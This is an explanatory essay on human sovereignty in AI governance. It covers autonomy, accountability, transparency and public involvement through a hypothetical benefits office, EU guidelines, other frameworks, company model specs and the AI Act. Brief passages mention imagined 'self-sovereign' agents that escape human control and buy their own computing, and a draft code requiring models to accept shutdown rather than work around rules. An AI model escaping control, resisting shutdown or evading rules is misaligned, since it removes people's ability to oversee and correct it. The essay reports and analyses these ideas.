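# Human sovereignty and the conditions for good AI: autonomy, accountability, transparency and public involvement

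## What do "human sovereignty" and "good AI" mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "human sovereignty" means that people, individually and collectively, have final authority over the decisions that shape their lives and future. Many governments, companies and scholars hold that AI is good only if people keep that authority. They usually tie the idea to the values of autonomy, accountability, transparency and public involvement.

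An open quarrel over the idea began in the autumn of 2026. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. They run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its frontier model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that people should cede some decisions to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender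 their free will. Within a week, Marshall (2026) wrote in TIME's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

### Whose authority, and over what

Writers use "human sovereignty" for three kinds of authority. Personal sovereignty is a person's authority over their own life, such as where to work or which medical treatment to accept. Popular sovereignty is a people's authority over its laws and the officials who apply them. In the widest sense, human sovereignty is humanity's authority over its own future, including whether to build superintelligence at all. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman spoke of preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". That phrase covers the personal and widest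 senses but doesn't mention a people's authority over its laws. Amodei emphasised this popular sense. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

People can keep one kind of authority while losing another. A parliament might legitimately vote for an automated tax system that gives taxpayers no way to contest a demand. One country's voters might approve a superintelligence that would change life everywhere else. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a future that many AI developers in San Francisco regard as good, in which people live in comfort while an AI sets the direction of civilisation. She asks how most of humanity would consent to this. No existing body could give that consent on humanity's behalf. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The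 Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes to fill part of this gap with a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Authority is also narrower than control. Roberts (2024), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, defines authority as legitimate control and argues that control over a digital technology is legitimate only if the people it affects consent. People may consent by taking part in decisions, or because the arrangement serves their needs well. The difference matters for AI because if a handful of executives firmly controlled a superintelligence, that would satisfy a demand for "human control" even though nearly everyone else had lost their say. Bryson and Theodorou (2019), in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, argue for human control of AI, but they assume that "at least some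 set of humans" controls governments and companies, and they leave open which humans benefit. Their argument is about keeping control with people rather than machines. Popular sovereignty also requires that the people in control answer to everyone else.

People can keep final authority without making every decision themselves. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework from a committee of European experts, calls its position "decide-to-delegate": people may hand decisions to a machine for good reason, provided they choose which ones and can take them back. Its example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot. OpenAI similarly said in September that agents did much of its research work, while people set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system (Fortune, 2026). A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful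 tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

By Castro's account, Amodei makes a related distinction between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is clear for a single car but harder to maintain across thousands of delegated tasks, because people could lose control of the whole without ever having chosen to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a world in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any longer, though no machine has formally replaced a government. People could also lose control by resigning themselves to it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers a lecture in which Ball said that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control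 of companies and governing bodies. In his view, people in the industry share this expectation "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and he urged his audience to reject it. People who believe such a forecast have less reason to resist, even though it does not show that the outcome would be good.

### AI sovereignty is something else

Governments that speak of "AI sovereignty" usually mean national control of the chips, data centres, data and models that a country's AI depends on. Roberts, who writes about the broader idea of digital sovereignty, divides the technology into layers, from minerals and chips through networks and cloud computing to algorithms, applications and devices. States and companies compete for control of each layer. In May 2020, for instance, Apple and Google offered health authorities a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool designed to stop them from building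 central databases of infections. Britain and Germany eventually accepted those terms, but France rejected them and built its own application.

A state can win that sort of contest without advancing human sovereignty. It might own every chip in its data centres and still give citizens no say in how officials use them, while a small country that rents its computing from abroad can guarantee each citizen an appeal to a person. But dependence on foreign suppliers can weaken popular sovereignty, because a legislature's decisions about an AI system count for less if a supplier can alter or withdraw the system at will.

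Some writers even apply the word to machines. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which Ball imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that operate beyond human control, earning money and buying their own computing power. Such agents would threaten human sovereignty in all three senses.

### What counts as good AI

"Good AI" has no settled definition. An engineer may mean a system that does its job accurately. In ethics, the phrase also covers a system's effects on people and the terms on which they live with it. Floridi and colleagues compared six documents and condensed their 47 principles into five. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They added "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The European Union uses a similar term, "trustworthy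 AI", for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust.

On this broader view, a highly accurate system can still be bad AI, for example because nobody can challenge its mistakes. The six documents overlap a good deal. All mention a need to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, and four state autonomy as a principle. But experts dominated the drafting, so the overlap is evidence of what specialists agree on, and only weak evidence of whether the public would accept the same list.

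### The four values in a benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office that pays part of poor tenants' rent, an AI agent now handles the claims that officials used to read. It reads each form, checks it against tax and tenancy records, grants or refuses the claim, and writes the letter. The agent completes a task from beginning to end, but each refusal is also an exercise of public power, so its work falls on both sides of Amodei's line between doing tasks and governing.

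Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own aims and act on them. Engineers also use the word for a machine's independence. The Montreal Declaration, one of the six documents in the comparison, uses both senses when it asks developers to promote the autonomy of human beings and to control that of computer systems. A tenant's autonomy suffers if she does not know that a machine is deciding her claim, cannot explain circumstances the form has no box for, or cannot reach a person. Under the decide-to-delegate model, the office chose to delegate and can reverse its choice, but the tenant had no say. Whether the arrangement respects "human" autonomy therefore depends on whose power to decide is meant. For the tenant, a right to ask for a human decision matters more than the office's ability to turn the system off.

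Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. In the benefits office, this means that a named official answers for refusals and a tribunal can overturn them and order payment. Bryson and Theodorou argue that the agent itself cannot take the official's place, because law works mainly by dissuasion, which relies on the human capacity to suffer from punishment, loss and isolation. They think engineers could not build this capacity into a machine. Philosophers may dispute that, but the agent still cannot take the official's place today, because no court has a sanction that would deter software, whereas fines and dismissal do deter the people who buy and run it. Floridi and colleagues likewise recommend a redress system that assigns responsibility to people or organisations, perhaps with an AI ombudsperson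 to investigate complaints.

Transparency means making facts about an AI system, its use or its maker available to the people who need them, and different people need different facts. The tenant needs to know why she was refused, in words she can follow. Floridi and colleagues ask for an explanation that is "factual, direct, and clear". The tribunal needs a record of what the agent checked and what it found. Legislators and journalists need error rates, broken down by group, and the terms of the contract with the supplier. If the office published the agent's entire code, the tenant would still not know why she lost her rent money.

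Public involvement is any process by which people outside government and AI companies inform or decide how AI is built or used. Floridi and colleagues want the public to help determine which decisions should not be delegated to AI at all, and they want consultation to shape the rules as well as measure opinion. *Human Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy paper from the Institute for Sustainable Development, distinguishes operations based on fact from decisions about norms, which helps to show where the public's contribution matters most. Whether a tenant pays 900 euros a month is a question of fact, and a vote would not improve the answer. But whether the office should forgive a missed deadline because the tenant was in hospital depends on what people owe one another, and tenants and taxpayers have as good a claim to settle that as the programmers who would otherwise do so by default.

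Each value depends on the others. A tribunal cannot judge conduct that it cannot see, and publishing error rates achieves little if nobody has the power to act on them. Citizens' approval of the system means little if they don't know how often it fails. Floridi and colleagues make the same point about delegation in general, arguing that people can sensibly choose who should decide only if they know how the AI would act in their place. Public involvement also depends on autonomy, because people need to be able to form their own views before they can contribute them. The values can also conflict. A majority may vote to abolish the tenant's appeal, and opening an office's case files to the public would expose the private lives of the people in them.

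### Part of good AI, a means to it, or a precondition

People who say that good AI "requires" human authority or one of the four values may be making any of three claims, which they often conflate.

One claim is that human sovereignty is part of what makes AI good, so an AI that governed very well without people's consent would still be flawed. Floridi and colleagues write of the "intrinsic value of human choice", and Amodei compares rule by AI to autocracy, arguing that even if concentrated authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

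Others value human control as a means to good results. According to Mills, those at Anthropic and elsewhere who favour ceding some decisions point to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they say, people should drive far less, if at all. This argument assumes that human control is worth having for the sake of safety, so there is no reason to keep it when machines are safer. But a means can be too valuable to give up for a single good result. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". If he is right, a person or society that gives up agency for greater safety also gives up the ability to change its mind about how much safety it wants.

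The remaining claim concerns timing. A precondition is something that must hold before anyone builds an AI system, releases it or gives it a power. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November contains one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. However, a precondition is only as strict as the test for meeting it, and nobody has said what counts as a demonstration or who decides whether one has succeeded. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, but his suspicion is reasonable until the test is defined.

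The claims are compatible. Floridi and colleagues value human choice for its own sake but still allow people to give it up where a machine's effectiveness outweighs the loss. Amodei, as Mills reports him, would hand over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" but keep people in charge of many others, even where they decide worse. His position is consistent if choice has a value of its own that is sometimes large and sometimes small, but he then has to say when it is large and when it is small.

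The benefits office example shows why the difference matters for policy. Suppose the law gives every tenant the right to have an official decide her claim, and a trial then compares the officials with the agent. Officials wrongly refuse 5 in every 100 eligible tenants, and the agent wrongly refuses 2. With 10,000 eligible tenants a year, officials would wrongly refuse 500 and the agent 200.

Someone who values human decision only as a means to correct decisions should now repeal the right and let the agent decide, unless officials bring some other benefit that the trial did not measure. Someone who thinks a human decision is part of treating a tenant properly has a reason to keep the right despite the result. They might make it optional, so that tenants who care most about a correct answer can choose the agent, but they should admit that some who choose an official will lose money they were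 due. Someone who believes in preconditions would keep the agent switched off, however well it did in the trial, until the tribunal is sitting, the explanations make sense to tenants and the named official is in post. For each year of waiting, 300 eligible tenants would go without their rent support. The delay may be justified if a hasty launch could do harm that is hard to undo, such as evictions, but the case for waiting is much weaker if the office can correct its mistakes within days.

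## What do the main ethical frameworks require?

The tribunal, the clear explanation and the named official in the benefits office all have counterparts in the ethical frameworks that governments, companies, churches and campaigners have written for AI over the past decade. Most of these texts are short lists of values. The European Union's 2019 guidelines are worth following in detail because they attempt to specify what each value would require of the people who build and run a system. EU lawmakers later turned part of the text into law.

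### From rights to a checklist

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 specialists from universities, industry and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The experts mostly took the lawful part of trustworthy AI as given and, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Building trustworthy AI Commission publishes new AI ethical guidelines*, concentrated on the ethical and robust parts.

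Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes how the guidelines move from rights to a checklist. The expert group started from fundamental rights that people in the EU already hold, such as dignity, liberty and equality before the law. From these it drew four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The list is close to the five principles of Floridi and colleagues, as one would expect, since Floridi also sat on the expert group. It omits their principle of doing good, which the group had included in its draft.

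Four principles give an engineer little to work with, so the experts turned them into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Autonomy, transparency and accountability each have a clear place on this list, but public involvement does not. The closest item, under fairness, is that developers should involve "relevant stakeholders" throughout a system's life, which a company could do by talking to its customers.

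Finally, the experts wrote questions that an organisation can use to check whether it meets each requirement. Volunteers tested an early version between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and the Commission collected their comments through a survey and in-depth interviews. The finished list is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

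### One requirement, followed all the way down

The requirement for human agency and oversight is based on the rights to dignity and liberty. The matching principle is respect for autonomy, which the experts took to mean that AI should strengthen people's abilities and never coerce or manipulate them. When designers divide work between people and machines, they should leave people real opportunities to choose.

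The corresponding requirement is that people can make informed decisions about a system and that someone oversees it. The experts allowed for three forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can step in at every decision. With a "human on the loop", people intervene in the design and then monitor the system as it runs. With a "human in command", someone decides whether and when to use the system and watches its wider effects.

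In the benefits office, an official who approved each refusal would be in the loop, a supervisor who tracked the refusal rate would be on the loop, and the head of the office, who could suspend the agent, would be in command. Of the three, only the official would read the tenant's form. The experts accepted any of these kinds of oversight in principle, with stricter testing where people have less oversight.

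According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide for people who build AI, the checklist has 19 questions under this requirement, divided into two groups, autonomy and oversight. One autonomy question asks whether people might be confused about whether a decision came from an algorithm. Others ask whether users might come to rely on the system too much, and what the organisation has done to prevent it. The oversight questions ask whether the overseers have been trained and whether there is a "stop button" or some other way to abort an operation safely.

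These questions would help an office that had never considered whether its officials would simply click "approve". But the framework starts with a right that belongs to the tenant and ends with questions the office answers about itself, and the ones on over-reliance concern the official at the screen. The tenant's ability to get a wrong decision corrected falls under a separate requirement, accountability, so the office could do well on human oversight while the tenant still had nobody to talk to. And because ALTAI is a self-assessment, the office faces no consequences for answering "no", or for answering "yes" too generously.

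### When principles conflict

The experts recognised that their principles would sometimes conflict. Their example is predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. It may help prevent harm by reducing crime, but it relies on surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty and privacy, and therefore on their autonomy.

They offered the rule of thumb that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, but this is hard to apply. Suppose that software helps a city's police choose which streets to patrol, and burglaries in one district fall from 200 a year to 170. Meanwhile, the police watch and stop the district's 5,000 residents more often. There is no common unit for comparing thirty fewer burglaries with several thousand small losses of privacy. The benefits may also go to different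 people from those who bear the harms, such as a young man whom the police stop every week.

The experts wrote that practitioners can't expect the principles to give them the right answer, and should reason from evidence rather than intuition. An organisation should identify the conflict, record how it weighed the two sides and keep the decision under review. If it can find no ethically acceptable compromise, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. This advice is about procedure, and its value depends on who takes part. The police department could keep careful records and still not be impartial when it weighs its own crime figures against other people's privacy.

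Under the guidelines, some rights cannot be weighed against other considerations. The experts gave human dignity as an example, but *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), an online summary of the text, points out that they did not list the rest. In the hypothetical trial at the benefits office, the agent wrongly refused fewer tenants than the officials did. That record can outweigh a tenant's claim to a human decision if the claim is a matter of autonomy, but not if it is a matter of dignity, however low the agent's error rate. The guidelines include both ideas but no test for which one applies, so the side that gets to classify the claim will usually win the dispute.

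### How other frameworks compare

International organisations have since addressed many of the same issues. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024.

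On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, this was the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone, and 13 states from four UN regions sponsored it. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts talks on international affairs, published ten Dumfries House Principles. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) traces them to a September meeting between King Charles III and AI industry leaders at a Scottish estate.

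| Framework | Autonomy | Accountability | Transparency | Public involvement | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues, 2018 | People choose what to delegate and can take it back | Redress, with responsibility assigned to people or organisations | Factual, direct and clear explanations | Consultation that helps to shape the rules | No |
| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | Respect for autonomy, with safeguards for human agency and oversight | Those who build or run AI answer for its proper functioning | Enough information for people to challenge a harmful result | Cooperation with stakeholders and dialogue about changes to work | No |
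| UNESCO, 2021 | People may cede control in limited settings, but not over life and death | Responsibility always rests with people or organisations | Notice when AI informs a decision | Participation by many groups, as part of one of ten principles | No |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Respect for dignity and individual autonomy | Responsibility for harm to human rights, with remedies | Transparency suited to the setting and the risk | Public discussion of important questions, "as appropriate" | Yes, on states that ratify it, once it is in force |
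| UN resolution 63/15, 2026 | Human dignity and agency "central" to AI | Accountability, remedies and checks on human rights effects | Explainability and access to information | Dialogue among many groups, and a fuller say for developing countries | No |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation | Human accountability where stakes are highest, including appeal to a person | AI "transparent by design" | A warning about data centres built without community engagement | No |

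The texts agree most on accountability and transparency. All six call for both, though the details vary in ways that would matter to someone with a complaint. The OECD calls for transparency so that people have the information they need to challenge a result. The phrase "transparent by design" doesn't specify what anyone should be able to see. The right of appeal in the Dumfries text has a similar gap. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on a report in Politico, explains that the right covers the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. A tenant about to lose her rent support might reasonably think her case was consequential, but the office could reply that housing is not on the list.

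On autonomy, UNESCO's text comes closest to the decide-to-delegate model. It accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, but says the choice to cede control must remain theirs. It also says that, as a general rule, life-and-death decisions should not be ceded to AI. The Council of Europe treaty includes autonomy as a value but sets no such limit.

The frameworks are weakest on public involvement. Floridi and colleagues want public consultation to help write the rules, and UNESCO includes participation among its principles. Under the treaty, governments should hold public discussions but may decide when. The Dumfries text mentions the public mainly as neighbours who may object to a data centre.

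The drafting of these texts was similarly uneven. Anyone could comment on the EU guidelines. The Ditchley Foundation developed the Dumfries principles through confidential discussions with participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as government, universities and charities. Confidentiality may have helped competitors speak frankly, and the King acknowledged disagreement. But because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot tell which proposals the companies resisted.

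Only the treaty creates new legal duties. A state that joins must apply it to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover the benefits office and its supplier. Each state chooses how to deal with the risks from other private companies. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. Resolution 63/15 creates no new duties, but in it states reaffirm that existing international law, including human rights law, applies to AI, and lawyers can cite that. Yuval Shany, who wrote the institute's commentary, welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

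Two more texts from 2026, neither legally binding, are mainly about who should be in charge. The stated purpose of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is to keep people in charge of AI, and it includes a clause on superintelligence. Its backers, which rarely campaign together, include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. This range suggests that concern about human control is not confined to one political camp. But the endorsements are weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll or a vote, because an organisation's leaders can sign without asking its members.

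In May, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In an October speech reported in Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. He also said that many of the right principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions to put them into practice.

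### What the surveys counted

Researchers began counting the principles in ethical frameworks almost as soon as organisations began publishing them. Their counts are dated, because they cover documents written before AI agents did much of people's work, but they show which values drafters chose first.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, coded the principles in 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them (87%), responsibility in 60 (71%), and freedom or autonomy in 34 (40%). Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents under eight themes. They found accountability in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and human control of technology in 69%. Corrêa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics*, and transparency was again the most common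 principle, at 82.5%.

Human control was more common in the second survey than autonomy was in the first, but the two are different. A document counts towards human control if it calls for a company to have someone monitor its system, even if it offers nothing to the people the system affects. The surveys also used different samples, so their figures can't show a rise between 2019 and 2020.

Participation is even harder to find. It is not among the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues identified or the eight themes in the 2020 survey. Fjeld and colleagues did record calls for collaboration among many groups, but they classified them under professional responsibility. This fits the documents, whose drafters mostly treated consultation as something a conscientious developer does and seldom as something the public is entitled to.

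One plausible reason is that transparency requires drafters to give up less. A company can publish a report about its system and still make every decision itself, but if other people have a real right to take part, they may decide differently. Nearly all the documents came from governments, companies and expert bodies, the groups that would have to share power. The counts can't prove this explanation. A passing mention of transparency also scores the same as a chapter on it, so a high count doesn't show that anyone acted on the principle.

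### Rules that companies write for their models

AI companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave. These differ from the frameworks above because a company can use them in training and so build the rules into the product.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes a new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. The model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

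Microsoft published a draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" in September. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above a model's capability, independence and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

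Microsoft's ranking is easier to check than OpenAI's reliance on the model's judgement, because a tester can order a model to stop and see whether it does. OpenAI's approach should cope better with situations that nobody foresaw, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when a model has judged badly.

Both documents deal mainly with the relation between a model and the people directing it. If the benefits office tells its agent to refuse every late form, a faithful agent will probably do so unless the instruction crosses one of the company's boundaries. An agent that accepts shutdown will stop if the office tells it to. Neither quality helps the tenant whose form was late because she was in hospital. She needs someone with authority over the office, which the model's good behaviour cannot provide. The companies also set the boundaries and can change them, so a tenant who wanted a different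 rule would have to persuade a software company, or a legislature with power over it.

### The objection that principles change nothing

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made the best-known case against relying on such lists. He challenged the comparison with medicine that Floridi and colleagues had relied on. Medical ethics works as well as it does, he argued, because doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. The profession also has a long history of working out what good conduct means in particular cases, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and the power to discipline or expel those who fall short.

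AI development has little of this. An engineer's first duty is normally to an employer, whose interests may differ from those of the people the system affects. No licensing body can bar the engineer from practising. Mittelstadt thought that when everyone endorses "fairness" under such conditions, the agreement may only hide deep disagreement about what the word requires.

The word "bias" illustrates his point. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a critique from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, argues that "getting rid of bias" is not a feasible goal because different definitions of fairness conflict. Someone has to choose which biases to accept, and that choice needs public legitimacy. To rule anything out, a framework must also answer two questions that AlgorithmWatch asked: what would count as untrustworthy AI, and what would the legal consequences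 of using it be?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, went further and accused industry of "ethics washing", or cultivating ethical debate to put off binding law. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), published as the guidelines came out, he wrote that he and a colleague had been asked to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the phrase "red lines", and the final text refers only to "critical concerns". Metzinger counted four ethicists among the group's 52 members.

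Metzinger was involved in the dispute, but the change he describes is visible in the text. It weakened the guidelines by turning prohibitions ("red lines") into considerations to be weighed against others ("critical concerns").

The same complaint applies to the Dumfries House Principles. Thesis9 notes that they carry no penalties and that no body checks whether companies follow them. It is also unclear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling them "signatories", but the Ditchley Foundation's announcement refers only to participants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman (Ghana), 2026) reports that he also said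 companies can't go on as if they get to decide what happens.

Voluntary principles may still do some good. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and regulators can quote them against a company that removes any route to a human appeal. This pressure works only on conduct that outsiders can see and on companies that care about their reputation. Mittelstadt's argument is compatible with this benefit. He objected to principles *alone*, and medicine's principles also did little until courts and licensing bodies backed them. His objection therefore supports having institutions enforce the principles, which is close to what the Pope asked for in October.

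### From guidelines to the AI Act

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that some of the principles became law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's drafters drew explicitly on the 2019 guidelines. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions, requires disclosure for a third group that includes chatbots, and leaves most other systems largely alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including frontier models.

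The benefits office's system would count as high-risk under the Act, as does any AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The company that supplied the agent would have to assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, monitor its performance afterwards, and assess it again after a "substantial modification". Human oversight, accuracy, data governance and transparency were advice in 2019, but are now legal requirements for selling such a system. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%.

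The Act also includes one of Metzinger's red lines, a ban on social scoring, in which people are treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context because of a score based on their behaviour or character. It doesn't cover his other example, because it excludes AI used solely for military purposes. So the guidelines did not block binding law, as he had feared they would, but not everything was carried over into it.

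The Act also leaves environmental well-being and stakeholder participation in design, both of which the 2019 experts had asked for, mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. Public involvement was the least developed of the four values in the guidelines, and it remained so in the law. For most high-risk systems, including those that decide on benefits, the supplier does the assessment, as with ALTAI. Unlike ALTAI, though, the Act lets an authority demand the paperwork and punish false answers.

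Making a requirement legally binding doesn't make it less vague either. Ferrario examines when an updated system is still the same system. In one of his cases, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients by priority. A disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, and the supplier retrains the model overnight for about a month, adding new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. The supplier insists that it is the same system, while many clinicians think it has become a different one that needs a full and costly reassessment.

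The answer determines whether the law's main safeguard applies again. Ferrario argues that the answer should depend on whether the system still has the same purpose and meets the same commitments on, for example, accuracy and fairness. He also finds that the Act itself contains no test for whether two copies or versions in use at the same time count as one system, which matters when a supplier wants to reuse one hospital's safety evidence at another. At least regulators and courts, whose rulings bind the supplier, will answer such questions, whereas under the guidelines the supplier would have answered them alone.

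The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but has taken effect in stages. Its bans applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Legislators originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2027 for those on high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

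In November 2025, with the technical standards for high-risk systems running late, the Commission proposed postponing both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The supplier of the benefits agent would already have to meet the assessment and oversight duties under the original timetable, but could have until December 2027 under the later one. That is more than eight years after the experts first recommended those duties.

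## When does AI respect a person's autonomy?

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions is already in force. To apply that ban, or any principle about autonomy, regulators need to know what makes a decision a person's own. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) points out that some policy documents don't define autonomy, and those that do disagree about what it means. The EU's expert group wanted to protect people from coercion, deception and manipulation, while other drafters wanted people to keep the power to decide. A rule against online manipulation serves the first aim but not the second, since it wouldn't help a passenger who wants to take control of a driverless car.

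### Authenticity and agency

Prunkl argues that both aims belong to autonomy, because governing oneself requires authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are their own rather than products of manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires real options and the competence to choose among them.

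AI can damage authenticity by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions, or by giving them false beliefs, as when a social media feed amplifies conspiracy theories. It can also do so without manipulating or deceiving anyone, because people tend to adapt their preferences to the options available. For example, a listener whose music app keeps recommending the same few styles may come to prefer them.

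Prunkl lists four threats to agency. Biased software can block a patient's access to health care, and mass surveillance can restrict basic liberties. People who routinely hand medical or financial decisions to AI may lose the competence to make them. Finally, a system may override someone's choice for their own good. In the benefits office, a wrongful refusal damages the tenant's agency even if nobody has influenced what she believes or wants.

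Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who considers a decision authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Researchers therefore can't detect manipulation from clicks alone and have to ask people whether they stand by what they did. But an influence strong enough to change a decision may also shape the person's reflection on it. If a chatbot has convinced a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he will stand by his decision to confront them. Christman requires the reflection to be free of distortion, but then someone other than the man has to judge whether it is.

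### What other people owe

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, start from the duties other people have toward a person. Other people should not physically obstruct someone's choices, or coerce, manipulate, indoctrinate or deceive them. They should not use nudges they could not openly admit to, or decide on someone's behalf what is best for them. They should discourage blind deference, treat a person as capable of self-government, and accept how that person defines themselves. Software fails to accept a user's self-definition if it guesses their gender and offers no way to correct the guess.

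Laitinen and Sahlgren don't think that today's AI can literally respect anyone. They compare it to a clock, which has no duty to tell the time but should let people read the time from it. Similarly, AI systems have no duties but should not obstruct human autonomy. Designers, sellers, users and legislators have the duty to ensure that they don't, so a company cannot excuse a manipulative chatbot by saying that software has no duties.

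Laitinen and Sahlgren also draw on relational theories, which hold that autonomy depends on how other people treat a person. With other people's support, children develop the capacity to govern themselves, and an adult whom others treat as incapable may come to believe it. Money, culture and information matter too, but Laitinen and Sahlgren class these, like oxygen, as preconditions of autonomy rather than parts of it. This distinction keeps the concept from including everything a person needs.

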